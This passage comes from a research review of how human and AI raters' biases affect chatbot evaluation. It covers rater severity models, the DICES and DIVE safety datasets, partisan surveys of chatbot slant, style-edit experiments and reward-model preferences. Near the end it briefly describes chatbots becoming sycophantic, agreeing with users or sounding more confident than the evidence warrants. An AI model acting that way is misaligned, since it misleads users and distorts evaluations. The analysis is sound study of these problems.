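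They also do not test whether the new order could have arisen by chance. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran such a test on 12 language models that graded student essays. The models differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Sunkavalli ranked them by their agreement with human graders, before and after removing severity, and compared the changes in order with those produced by random shuffling. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the kappa scale, below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. Correcting for large differences in severity therefore does not necessarily change a ranking.

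Summary length also complicates the comparison, and no model of rater severity can correct for it. Stiennon and colleagues trained the feedback models on Reddit posts, and these models' news summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news. At similar lengths, the larger feedback model nearly matched T5 on raw scores. Part of T5's lead may therefore reflect its summaries' greater coverage rather than differences among raters.

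### From individual raters to groups

The Rasch model estimates how severe each rater is but does not explain why. To find out whether severity varies with raters' backgrounds, researchers need many raters from each background to judge the same items. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected such ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe.

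In the part of the dataset with the cleanest design, 123 people in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 judgements per conversation, while most projects collect three to five. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as a judgement of "unsafe". About 33 per cent of the judgements were "unsafe", just over 60 per cent were "safe" and the rest were "unsure". A larger part of the dataset has 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 of 173 raters from the United States and India.

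An average rating can hide disagreement between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70 per cent of the Black raters but only 36 per cent of the White raters. They all read the same conversation, so differences in the text cannot explain the gap.

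Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for such differences across the whole dataset with multilevel models, which estimate effects for individuals and for groups at the same time. In simplified form, their model is

rating = α + αᵢ + γⱼ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

where α is the overall level, αᵢ belongs to the rater and γⱼ to the conversation. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise, and β is that group's effect. The rater term does the work of severity in the Rasch model, but the group terms account for part of it first. The model also pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, so that a rater with few ratings does not get an extreme value by luck.

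The data covered 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and 101,286 judgements. Race and gender had no clear effects on their own, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to object to a conversation, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to call one unsafe. Only 24 of the raters were East Asian, so the estimate for East Asian women is based on a handful of people who each judged many conversations. Having them rate more conversations would measure their views more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether other East Asian women share them.

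A model with only the rater and conversation terms explained 58.8 per cent of the variance. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4 per cent. The simpler model had assigned most of the variance explained by the added terms to individual raters or conversations. On their own, the added terms accounted for 28.1 per cent, far more than the 2.3 per cent that Li and colleagues attributed to raters' traits. However, the largest differences were between phases, and the last phase had both a different panel and different conversations, so the 28.1 per cent cannot be treated as the effect of demographics.

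DIVE, the successor dataset for AI-generated images, has a more carefully balanced panel. *Whose View of Safety?* describes 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each rater judged about 50 of the 1,000 images with their prompts, so 20 to 30 people from different groups saw each image. Overall, the raters' agreement statistic was low, at 0.24.

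The DIVE researchers compared groups with rank tests instead of a multilevel model, adjusting for the raters' other characteristics and the topic of the image. A rank test estimates how often a random member of one group gives a higher score than a random member of another, and 0.5 means no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black over White raters and 0.55 for women over men. Black and White raters' scores therefore overlap heavily despite the gap between their averages, and a rater's ethnicity would poorly predict any single judgement.

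Small differences between individuals can still change a panel's verdict. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew a panel of five raters from one group and a panel of five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the "bias" category that the other panels would probably have passed.

These figures probably overstate how much groups of raters disagree about ordinary images, because the researchers chose images that had divided an earlier panel of raters trained in safety policy. Differences in income, region or politics may also account for part of the gap between Black and White raters, since researchers cannot assign ethnicity at random.

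### How many raters, and how well the models fit

Generalizability theory uses the same kind of data to plan an evaluation. It splits the variance of the scores among items, raters and whatever remains, then predicts how reliable the average would be with a different number of raters. The figures from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* in the first section (0.871 for responses, 0.145 for severity and 0.391 for fit and noise) come from simulated data, but they show the method well. If n raters score every response,

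reliability = 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391 / n)

and if each response gets its own set of n raters, severity becomes part of the error:

reliability = 0.871 / (0.871 + (0.145 + 0.391) / n)

Without full crossing, reliability falls from 0.69 to 0.62 with one rater and from 0.87 to 0.83 with three. Reaching 0.90 takes five raters per response with full crossing and six without it. A Rasch correction is meant to recover the lost reliability when full crossing is too expensive.

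The correction works well only if severity is a stable trait, as it seems to be in some data. *VetScore* (2026) applied a many-facet Rasch model to students' and practitioners' scores for the potential harm of claims in answers to veterinary questions. The raters' thresholds differed substantially, but each person used the scale consistently, so their low agreement came largely from differences in how they used the scale.

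Other data fit these models less well. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists their common assumptions: a rater is equally severe towards everything they rate, severity does not depend on the order of rating, and true qualities follow a bell curve. Raters who tire halfway through a batch, or who are harsher on one chatbot than on another, violate these assumptions. In the summarization study, the estimated severity of several raters varied from source to source, which suggests either that their severity was not stable or that the estimates were noisy.

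*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested item response theory models, the family that includes Rasch models, in 18,000 simulated conditions based on AI benchmarks. Some popular estimation methods ranked AI systems unreliably when there were few systems or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve. The simulations had no human raters, so the results do not apply directly to the summarization study, but similar problems could arise there because it had only 19 sources and the raters' scores were heavily skewed.

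Even a model that fits adequately can leave much of the disagreement between raters unexplained. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to ratings of the same summaries by 17 language models. The model of the human ratings passed the usual checks, but its predictions were typically off by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Those errors include any political or cultural reaction to a particular text.

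Cong and colleagues also used separate fits, but they mostly compared correlations, which do not change when one scale is shifted above the other. The two panels' quality estimates correlated at 0.37. The leftover errors for each summary and dimension correlated at only 0.15, so the people and the language models mostly had trouble with different cases.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, avoided the problem of separate zeros by anchoring. They took a collection of social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness, fixed each comment's score at the value from the human ratings, and then estimated the severity of nine language models on that scale. They also added a term for each combination of a language model and the group that a comment attacked, and 82 of these 126 terms differed significantly from zero. For example, all nine models called comments about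 Muslims hateful more readily than their general severity predicted. The same kind of term could show whether human raters are harsher on one chatbot than on another, provided that all the ratings are on one scale.

### A bias that all the raters share

Severity in these models is always relative. When the software sets the average severity to zero, a panel of 15 harsh raters gets the same severity estimates as a panel of 15 lenient ones with the same differences between them. On the human scale in Sachdeva and Boudol's work, all nine language models were more likely to rate text as hateful than the median person. A statistical model fitted to those nine models' ratings alone could have ranked them by severity, but could not have shown that they all fell on the same side of the median person.

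Harshness that all raters share does not affect a ranking if it lowers every score equally, but a shared bias towards some items does. Suppose every rater unknowingly adds half a logit of quality for each extra ten words. A summary that is 20 words longer than another then gains one logit, half the gap between the lenient and the severe rater in the earlier example. No rater looks unusual, because all of them do it, and the model assigns the extra logit to θ, the quality of the summary.

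The simulation in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* contained this flaw. Its author gave the simulated AI raters, but not the simulated human ones, a preference for long responses. Repeated runs of the same AI rater agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.91 and 0.94), and the AI raters' average correlated at 0.88 with the human average. The estimated variance from real differences between responses even rose, because it now included the effect of length. The bias appeared only when the author compared the gap between AI and human scores with the length of each response.

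Real panels can come to share a bias in several ways. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters to agree with the researchers and kept checking that they did. The raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent). This makes the data consistent, but any taste the researchers shared could pass to the whole panel. If all 15 raters distrusted machine-written text and could recognise it, their distrust would be mistaken for low quality in the AI summaries. Seeing AI suggestions before they decide can also give annotators a shared bias.

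Detecting a bias that all the raters share requires a standard from outside the panel. In the DICES data, a safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34 per cent of the 350 conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30 per cent, and the reverse happened in 4 per cent. These differences do not show who was right, because the experts belonged to the team that writes the safety guidelines and may share a bias of their own. A second panel with opposite leanings, such as Democrats alongside Republicans, can also reveal a bias shared within one panel, but not one common to both.

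## Democrats and Republicans judging the political slant of chatbots

When two groups of raters have opposite loyalties, their biases should push their ratings in opposite directions. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) shows how strong this pattern can be, using an experiment with television news. In September 1982, militiamen massacred civilians in two Beirut refugee camps, shortly after Israeli troops had moved into the west of the city. American networks reported at length on whether Israel shared the blame. In the experiment, 144 Stanford students watched 36 minutes of this coverage. Of these students, 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 were neutral or mixed in their sympathies.

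| Average judgement of the same programmes | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Favourable references to Israel | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Unfavourable references to Israel | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative to Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students each thought the programmes favoured the other side, a pattern now known as the hostile media effect. They also disagreed about what the programmes contained. Pro-Arab students reported more favourable than unfavourable references to Israel, while pro-Israeli students reported over three times as many unfavourable references as favourable ones.

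Different impressions of the content explained only part of the disagreement about its fairness. The two sides still disagreed after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for the content each student reported. A viewer who believes the facts overwhelmingly support one side will think an even-handed report is slanted towards the other.

Everyone watched the same programmes, so the gap of 3.8 points between the two partisan groups must come from the viewers. It belongs to the fit term in the sum from the first section. The average is harder to interpret because it depends on how many students were in each group. Across all 144 students it is 3.9, which looks like a bias against Israel, but the pro-Israeli students outnumbered the pro-Arab ones by more than two to one. Giving the two partisan groups equal weight produces an average of 4.8, close to the midpoint of 5.

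The neutral students' ratings cannot settle the matter. They were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every measure, but Vallone and colleagues point out that American opinion generally favoured Israel, so people who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realising it. Using better-informed partisans would not have helped either, because students on both sides who rated their own knowledge more highly saw more bias against their side.

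The effect does not always appear. In pilot studies after the 1980 presidential election, supporters of Carter and Reagan rated newspaper and magazine articles and showed no general tendency to see bias against their own side. Few of them felt strongly about either candidate, and the election no longer mattered to most of them.

### How paired answers become a slant score

Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford ran the survey introduced in the first section, in which Americans judged the political slant of chatbots' answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements, an average of 18 each.

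Respondents compared two answers at a time without seeing which models had written them. According to Grimmer in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, they said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias.

A simple score that fits the published figures counts a slant towards Democrats as −1, a slant towards Republicans as 1 and no slant as 0. The average is then

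slant score = share of judgements "towards Republicans" − share of judgements "towards Democrats"

OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. On this reading, 17 per cent of judgements could have been "towards Democrats" and the rest "no slant", or 50 per cent could have been "towards Democrats" and 33 per cent "towards Republicans", which would mean people disagreed sharply. A score of zero is just as ambiguous, because Democrats who see a slant to the right can cancel out Republicans who see one to the left. Researchers have to look at each party separately to find out which has happened.

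Hiding the models' names prevents opinions about particular companies from affecting the scores, but a general belief that chatbots lean left could still lower every model's score. Having each person rate a pair of answers is similarly limited. A person who is quick to see bias will tend to see it in both answers, so pairing protects the comparison between models but not the measurement of how far each one is from neutral. The survey's ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than its finding that nearly all of them lean left.

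### Both parties see a slant to the left

Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in the models of seven.

Respondents perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. On average, the perceived slant of models from Google and DeepSeek was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so any slant that either party saw in them must have been slight or offset by other respondents. Both Democrats and Republicans rated xAI's models as the second most slanted after OpenAI's, even though xAI advertises unbiased answers. The company's reputation probably doesn't explain this, since respondents did not know which answers came from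 xAI.

Fox Business reports that respondents saw a left slant in o3's answers on 27 of 30 topics and no slant on the other three. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they saw a left slant on six topics, a right slant on three and none on 21. Gemini's average of −0.02 therefore combines neutral ratings on most topics with left and right ratings on the other nine.

Hall and his colleagues repeated the survey in late summer 2025 with newer models. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that respondents now saw the strongest left slant in Grok, xAI's model. Republicans again saw more of a slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw a slant in three of the five major models. In the death penalty example, respondents judged an answer from Amazon's Nova to lean fairly far right, which is evidence that they didn't simply call every chatbot answer left-wing.

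If perceived slant came only from the raters' loyalties, Democrats should have seen a slant to the right where Republicans saw one to the left, as the two groups of students did with the news from Beirut. To see what their agreement implies, let x be an answer's position on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), D the point that Democrats consider neutral and R the point that Republicans consider neutral. Then

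slant seen by Democrats = x − D

slant seen by Republicans = x − R

Suppose each party thinks a fair answer would favour its own side a little, so that D is −2 and R is 2. An answer at 0 then looks two points too far right to Democrats and two points too far left to Republicans, which is the hostile media effect. An answer at −5 looks too far left to both, by three points for Democrats and seven for Republicans. The survey found the second pattern for most models.

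The difference between the parties' ratings is D − R, whatever the answer. Their agreement about direction depends on the answer, because both see a slant to the left only if the answer lies to the left of both neutral points. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of such a slant, because the hostile media effect should make Democrats slow to notice a slant in their own favour. When they do report one, partisan loyalty is an unlikely reason.

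### The same models with an instruction to be neutral

Hall and his colleagues also instructed the models to take a neutral stance and asked people to judge the new answers. On the death penalty, a Google model now acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states were divided. Harrison reports that such answers more often contained words like "balance", "complex" and "sides". Respondents saw less slant in them, rated them as better and said they would be more likely to use the models.

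Comparing the default answers with the instructed ones is less vulnerable to disagreement about what counts as neutral. If the instruction moves an answer from x to y, each party's rating should change by y − x, wherever that party places the neutral point. If similar people judged both versions, the change in ratings must come from the change in the text. The result shows that raters considered the default answers further left than the instructed ones, but it doesn't establish that the instructed answers were neutral.

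The formula predicts the same change for both parties, but Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant particularly among Republicans. Republicans may respond more strongly to signs of balance, which would be a genuine interaction. The difference could also come from the scoring, because fewer Democrats had seen a slant in the original answers, so there were fewer such judgements for the instruction to change.

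Hall concludes from the later survey that people prefer balance to agreement. Democrats rated the quality of answers with a Democratic slant higher than Republicans did, and the reverse was true for answers with a Republican slant, but everyone rated unslanted answers much higher. If the same people rated both slant and quality, though, they may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it. Similarly, people's guesses about who wrote a text may depend on whether they liked it.

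### Where neutral lies

The invented ratings of −3 from Democrats and −7 from Republicans came from an answer at −5, with neutral points at −2 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans. An answer at 0 would get the same ratings if the neutral points were 3 and 7. Both neutral points would then be to the right of the centre, and the perceived slant would come from the raters. The two parties' ratings cannot distinguish these cases, just as a Rasch model cannot distinguish a harsh panel from a lenient one.

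Americans of both parties could well judge slant against the same reference point. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept publicly funded healthcare, which many Americans consider left-wing. The reference point can also change over time. According to the post, most Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs with pride, so an unchanged answer about tariffs may look further left today than it did ten years ago.

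Hall accepts that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer, and he treats slant as relative. The three researchers told Fox Business that they were measuring how users perceive the models, not assessing the companies' motives. The article opens with a broader claim, that all major language models have a left-wing bias.

An alternative is to define bias by features of the text. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses five criteria, including emphasising one legitimate view over others and refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason. People can then disagree about the criteria instead. Fisher (2025), for example, lists refusal as one way an AI system can approximate neutrality. Hall objects that OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models to apply such criteria, and reports that models' judgements of slant often differ from the public's.

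The way the questioner sets up the test also affects the results of counting arguments. In 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they gave arguments from the left, the right or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments, while 93 per cent of those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides. OpenAI and Google were at opposite ends, as in the original survey, but the order in between was different. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments 70 per cent of the time and Grok 40 per cent. Either the newer models or the different method could explain the change in order.

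The LessWrong post repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and got similar results, then relaxed the conditions one by one. Without the Post's 30-word limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62 per cent. Without any of the Post's instructions about style, it fell to 34 per cent. The share fell to 15.8 per cent after the LessWrong post also excluded questions on which fewer than 30 per cent of Democrats took the left-leaning side or fewer than 30 per cent of Republicans took the right-leaning one, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

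These figures concern the Post's test, but the average in the survey of partisans also depends on its 30 topics and how the researchers worded them. If a question's right-wing option is unpopular, a model can look left-leaning merely for rejecting a position that most Republicans also reject.

The choice of measure matters in practice because an executive order requires US federal agencies to demand "ideological neutrality" from vendors of language models. News coverage of the Post's test, such as Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, still cited the order. When Hall wrote about this requirement in late 2025, it came with no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, so a model could pass one reasonable test and fail another.

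### Ratings meant to send a message

Respondents may also report a slant they do not see. Chen (2025) objects in *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* that surveys like this one cannot prevent people from giving insincere answers to send a partisan message. A Republican who thinks technology companies are hostile to conservatives might call every answer left-wing in protest. Vallone and colleagues had a similar concern about complaints to broadcasters, since partisans sometimes allege bias in the hope of better treatment.

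Insincere answers could explain why Republicans reported more slant than Democrats, but they do not easily explain why Democrats reported a left slant at all. A Democrat who wanted to help the party would deny that slant. A Democrat who wanted to embarrass the companies would have more reason to report a right slant, especially as Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes liberal alarm at Silicon Valley's closeness to the Trump administration. Insincere answers from Democrats would therefore probably reduce agreement between the two parties.

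Researchers who study factual beliefs can discourage insincere answers by paying for correct ones. Slant ratings have no correct answer, but researchers could pay Democrats for accurately predicting how Republicans will rate a text, and vice versa. Respondents who exaggerated would then earn less. These predictions would still measure beliefs about the other party more directly than they would measure the text's slant.

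### Values and facts

Another objection is that people may mistake accurate information for political bias. If the evidence on an issue supports the left, an accurate answer will look left-wing. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot resolve, and that Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant in answers on many of them.

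The reply works well for the death penalty, because people can agree on how many innocent prisoners the state has executed and still disagree about whether retribution justifies the risk. It works less well for tariffs, which were also among the 30 topics. People's views on tariffs depend on whether they value protecting an industry at consumers' expense, but also on how much they believe a tariff raises prices, which is a question of fact. If Democrats and Republicans share a mistaken belief about prices, an accurate answer could look slanted to both, so their agreement that an answer is slanted doesn't rule out that it is accurate.

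Hall told Harrison that he and his colleagues planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. He suggested that people might perceive bias simply because a chatbot sounds like someone stating facts. If so, some of the perceived slant could come from an answer's tone, regardless of the position it takes.

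## Answers edited to sound more confident, longer or vaguer

Experimenters can test Hall's suggestion about tone by editing one feature of an answer, such as its confidence, length or jargon, while keeping what it states. They then collect ratings of the original and the edited version. If the substance is the same and neither version names an author, any consistent difference in ratings comes from the raters' liking or dislike for that feature. The comparison works even when all the raters share a bias, whereas statistical models of rater severity would count that shared bias as quality.

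Ratings of unedited answers are harder to interpret. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the PRISM ratings, in which 1,396 people scored several chatbots' answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. Of the 12 features they measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. Each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more points. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but those answers may really have been more informative.

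### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether a confident style hides mistakes. They had five language models, all old by 2026, summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, and collected a fifth set of answers without a style instruction as a control.

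One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 answers for errors. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowd | Researchers | Crowd's rate as a share of the researchers' |
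|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The crowd rated the assertive answers 4.9 percentage points more accurate than the cautious ones, but the researchers found them 12.1 points less accurate. If the researchers were right, the crowd underestimated the error rate by 17 points more for assertive answers than for cautious ones. The researchers' labels separate the two kinds of bias because their error rate measures the content, while the crowd's underestimate measures the raters. Complex language had no similar effect on the crowd.

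The estimate of the content's accuracy is uncertain. The percentages correspond to errors in 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and Hosking and colleagues concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. But even if both styles were equally accurate, the crowd would have been wrong to see fewer errors in the assertive answers.

The models also wrote new answers for each style, so the substance changed. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Telling the models to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 per cent, and the remaining answers may have been to easier requests.

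Raters' general impression of an answer's quality may explain part of the effect. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, some answers responded to a different request from the one shown. Crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first decide whether an answer is good and then look for errors accordingly.

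### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers who plant errors in answers don't need to find them afterwards. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some had the spelling or grammar mistakes of a language learner. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words, and the researchers corrected any answer that did not fit its description.

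Judges compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

In the 377 crowdworkers' judgments, long answers with several major errors had an Elo rating of 1025, and short correct answers had 970. These ratings give the error-filled answers an expected score of 0.58 against the short correct ones, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The 20 expert judges, who held degrees from English-speaking countries, favored the short correct answers. Their judgments put the error-filled answers at 892 and the short correct ones at 1029, which lowers the expected score to 0.31. GPT-4, as a judge, also preferred the short correct answers, by 1096 to 861.

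Some of the errors were obvious, such as an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The crowdworkers' ratings were close together, as they would be if the workers had skimmed the answers, so inattention may explain more of the result than a preference for length. The expert figures come from only 200 comparisons. The short answers also contained less information, which gave judges a legitimate reason to rate them lower.

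### Rewriting an answer twice

Researchers can get closer to a true edit by having a language model rewrite an existing answer, but the model often changes more than they ask. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences about scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5 to 64 per cent of the paraphrases were more or less certain than the original, and most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. One paraphrase of a radiology report turned a possible lung disease into a definite cause. An edit meant to change only length could therefore change confidence too.

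Stricter instructions help. *RewardExplainer* (2026), for example, instructs the model not to fix mistakes, add facts or restructure the answer. Belem and colleagues found that instructions reduced the distortion of certainty but did not eliminate it.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed rewriting the answer a second time to reverse the first change. Suppose a model rewrites a gloomy film review as a cheerful one and also corrects its typing errors. If cheerfulness adds t points to the score and the corrections add c, then

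first rewrite − original = t + c

A second rewrite makes the review gloomy again but leaves the typing errors corrected, so

first rewrite − second rewrite = (t + c) − c = t

If t = 1 and c = 2, comparing the first rewrite with the original would make the effect of cheerfulness look three times as large as it is. The second rewrite therefore replaces the original as the control.

The correction assumes that the accidental changes are the same in both directions and that their effect adds to that of the intended change. Corrected typing errors probably meet the first assumption, but added facts do not, because a model may add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and remove them when asked to shorten it.

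### People and reward models judge the same pairs

Reber and colleagues designed their method for reward models, programs that score answers and usually learn from people's choices. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used double rewriting to compare four reward models with human judges. They tested length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

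GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority verdict was used. Crowdworkers judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness because the questions required specialist knowledge, so the judges for that feature knew what the study was about.

Where there was a clear majority, people preferred the longer answer in 34 per cent of pairs, compared with 60 per cent for the reward models. People preferred the answer with more jargon in 21 per cent of pairs, compared with 48 per cent for the reward models. Both chose the more structured answer about nine times out of ten. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs.

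The human verdicts were less solid than the published agreement rates suggest. Bharadwaj and colleagues left out pairs without a clear majority, then counted a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The rate therefore cannot fall below 66.7 per cent, even if every vote is split. If u is the share of unanimous votes, then

agreement rate = u + (1 − u) × 2/3

and u is three times the agreement rate minus 2.

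| Feature | Pairs with a majority | Published agreement rate | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 98 | 85.7% | 57% |
| Structure | 95 | 80.7% | 42% |
| Jargon | 91 | 77.3% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 74.1% | 22% |
| Length | 89 | 71.9% | 16% |

Three people choosing by coin toss would be unanimous 25 per cent of the time, or slightly less often if some declared a tie, so agreement on length and sycophancy was no better than chance. The overall lean against longer answers is too large to be luck, but a second panel would probably have reversed many individual verdicts. Some of the 39.4 per cent disagreement must therefore come from noise in the human votes, and a second human panel would have shown how much.

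People's dislike of the longer rewrites seems to contradict the PRISM ratings. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, also found that people preferred longer answers in two collections of unedited answers, and did so more strongly than six language models acting as judges. They warn that other differences between the answers could explain these associations. A long answer in ordinary use often contains more information, while a model told to lengthen an answer and change nothing else will mostly add padding. People may like the information and dislike the padding, in which case much of their apparent bias towards length is sound judgement.

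### How raters' preferences enter a model

The four reward models' training data help explain their preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs in which people had chosen the better answer. When only one answer was structured, people chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent in the edited pairs.

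The two sets of pairs involved different questions and probably different people, but the contrast suggests that raters did not like jargon for its own sake. Technical terms may have appeared more often in answers written with more expertise. A reward model trained on those choices can learn to reward the terms alone, which gives it a bias that its raters did not have. By contrast, people preferred structure in the edited pairs too.

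Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always the rejected one. The preference for jargon fell by 26 percentage points and for vagueness by 30. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that training pairs shape what a reward model prefers. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent. That rise may be due to chance, but penalising a feature that people like could well have that effect.

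There is weaker evidence that these preferences affect how chatbots write. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. However, the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than", which was seven times as frequent in language-technology papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019. They used four reward models to score sentences containing the phrase, then scored them again with the clause deleted or replaced by another of the same length, to rule out length as an explanation. The reward models gave higher scores to sentences with the phrase, and the raters behind public preference data also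 favoured it. But in Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, the phrase was no more common after training on preferences than before it, so a preference in the ratings does not always change how a model writes.

### Whose bias it is

A rater's tendency to favor confident prose is a predisposition. If a developer trains a chatbot on that rater's choices, the chatbot can learn to sound more certain than the evidence warrants, which is a content bias. The bias then comes from both the rater and the chatbot. Similar raters will also give the new chatbot high scores, so the bias will count as an improvement in the evaluation.

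Comparing an answer with a version edited to sound more confident measures how much raters reward confidence, but measuring how often the chatbot's confidence is misplaced requires checking its answers against the facts. Changing the raters may be harder than retraining the chatbot. Wu and Aji asked both GPT-4 and crowdworkers to score accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 better at penalising factual errors but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' judgements.

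Edited pairs also can't show when raters acquired a preference. Someone who reads chatbot answers every day may have come to expect lists because chatbots produce so many of them. That would be a bias induced by AI, but the experiment couldn't distinguish it from a lifelong preference.

Some tasks, such as giving advice about a career change, have no trusted answer that shows how confident a response should be. A rater who prefers the firmer version might be making a mistake or might reasonably want clear guidance. It is hard even to check whether an edit preserved the original level of confidence. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts expressed more certainty, agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25).

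Crowdworkers who judged the sycophancy pairs were about evenly split between the agreeable and the neutral replies. But the researchers had generated the users' opinions, such as the view that modern art is lazy, and the crowdworkers did not necessarily share them. They might respond differently when a chatbot agrees with their own opinions.

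## Chatbots that agree with the person rating them

The people who rated edited answers and the partisans who rated anonymised ones could all read the same text. In a conversation, however, a chatbot's answers depend partly on the user's opinions. An opponent of gun control may get a defence of gun rights while a supporter gets a defence of background checks, and both may rate the chatbot as completely fair. Tailoring answers to the user's opinions in this way is a form of sycophancy, which can also include flattery.

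In the sum from the first section, an item's slant, qⱼ, had the same value for all raters. In a conversation it becomes qᵢⱼ, with a different value for each rater, so it looks just like the fit term. Experimenters can still randomly assign people to chatbots that agree with them more or less, then compare groups that started with similar views.

### A one-sided chatbot that seems unbiased

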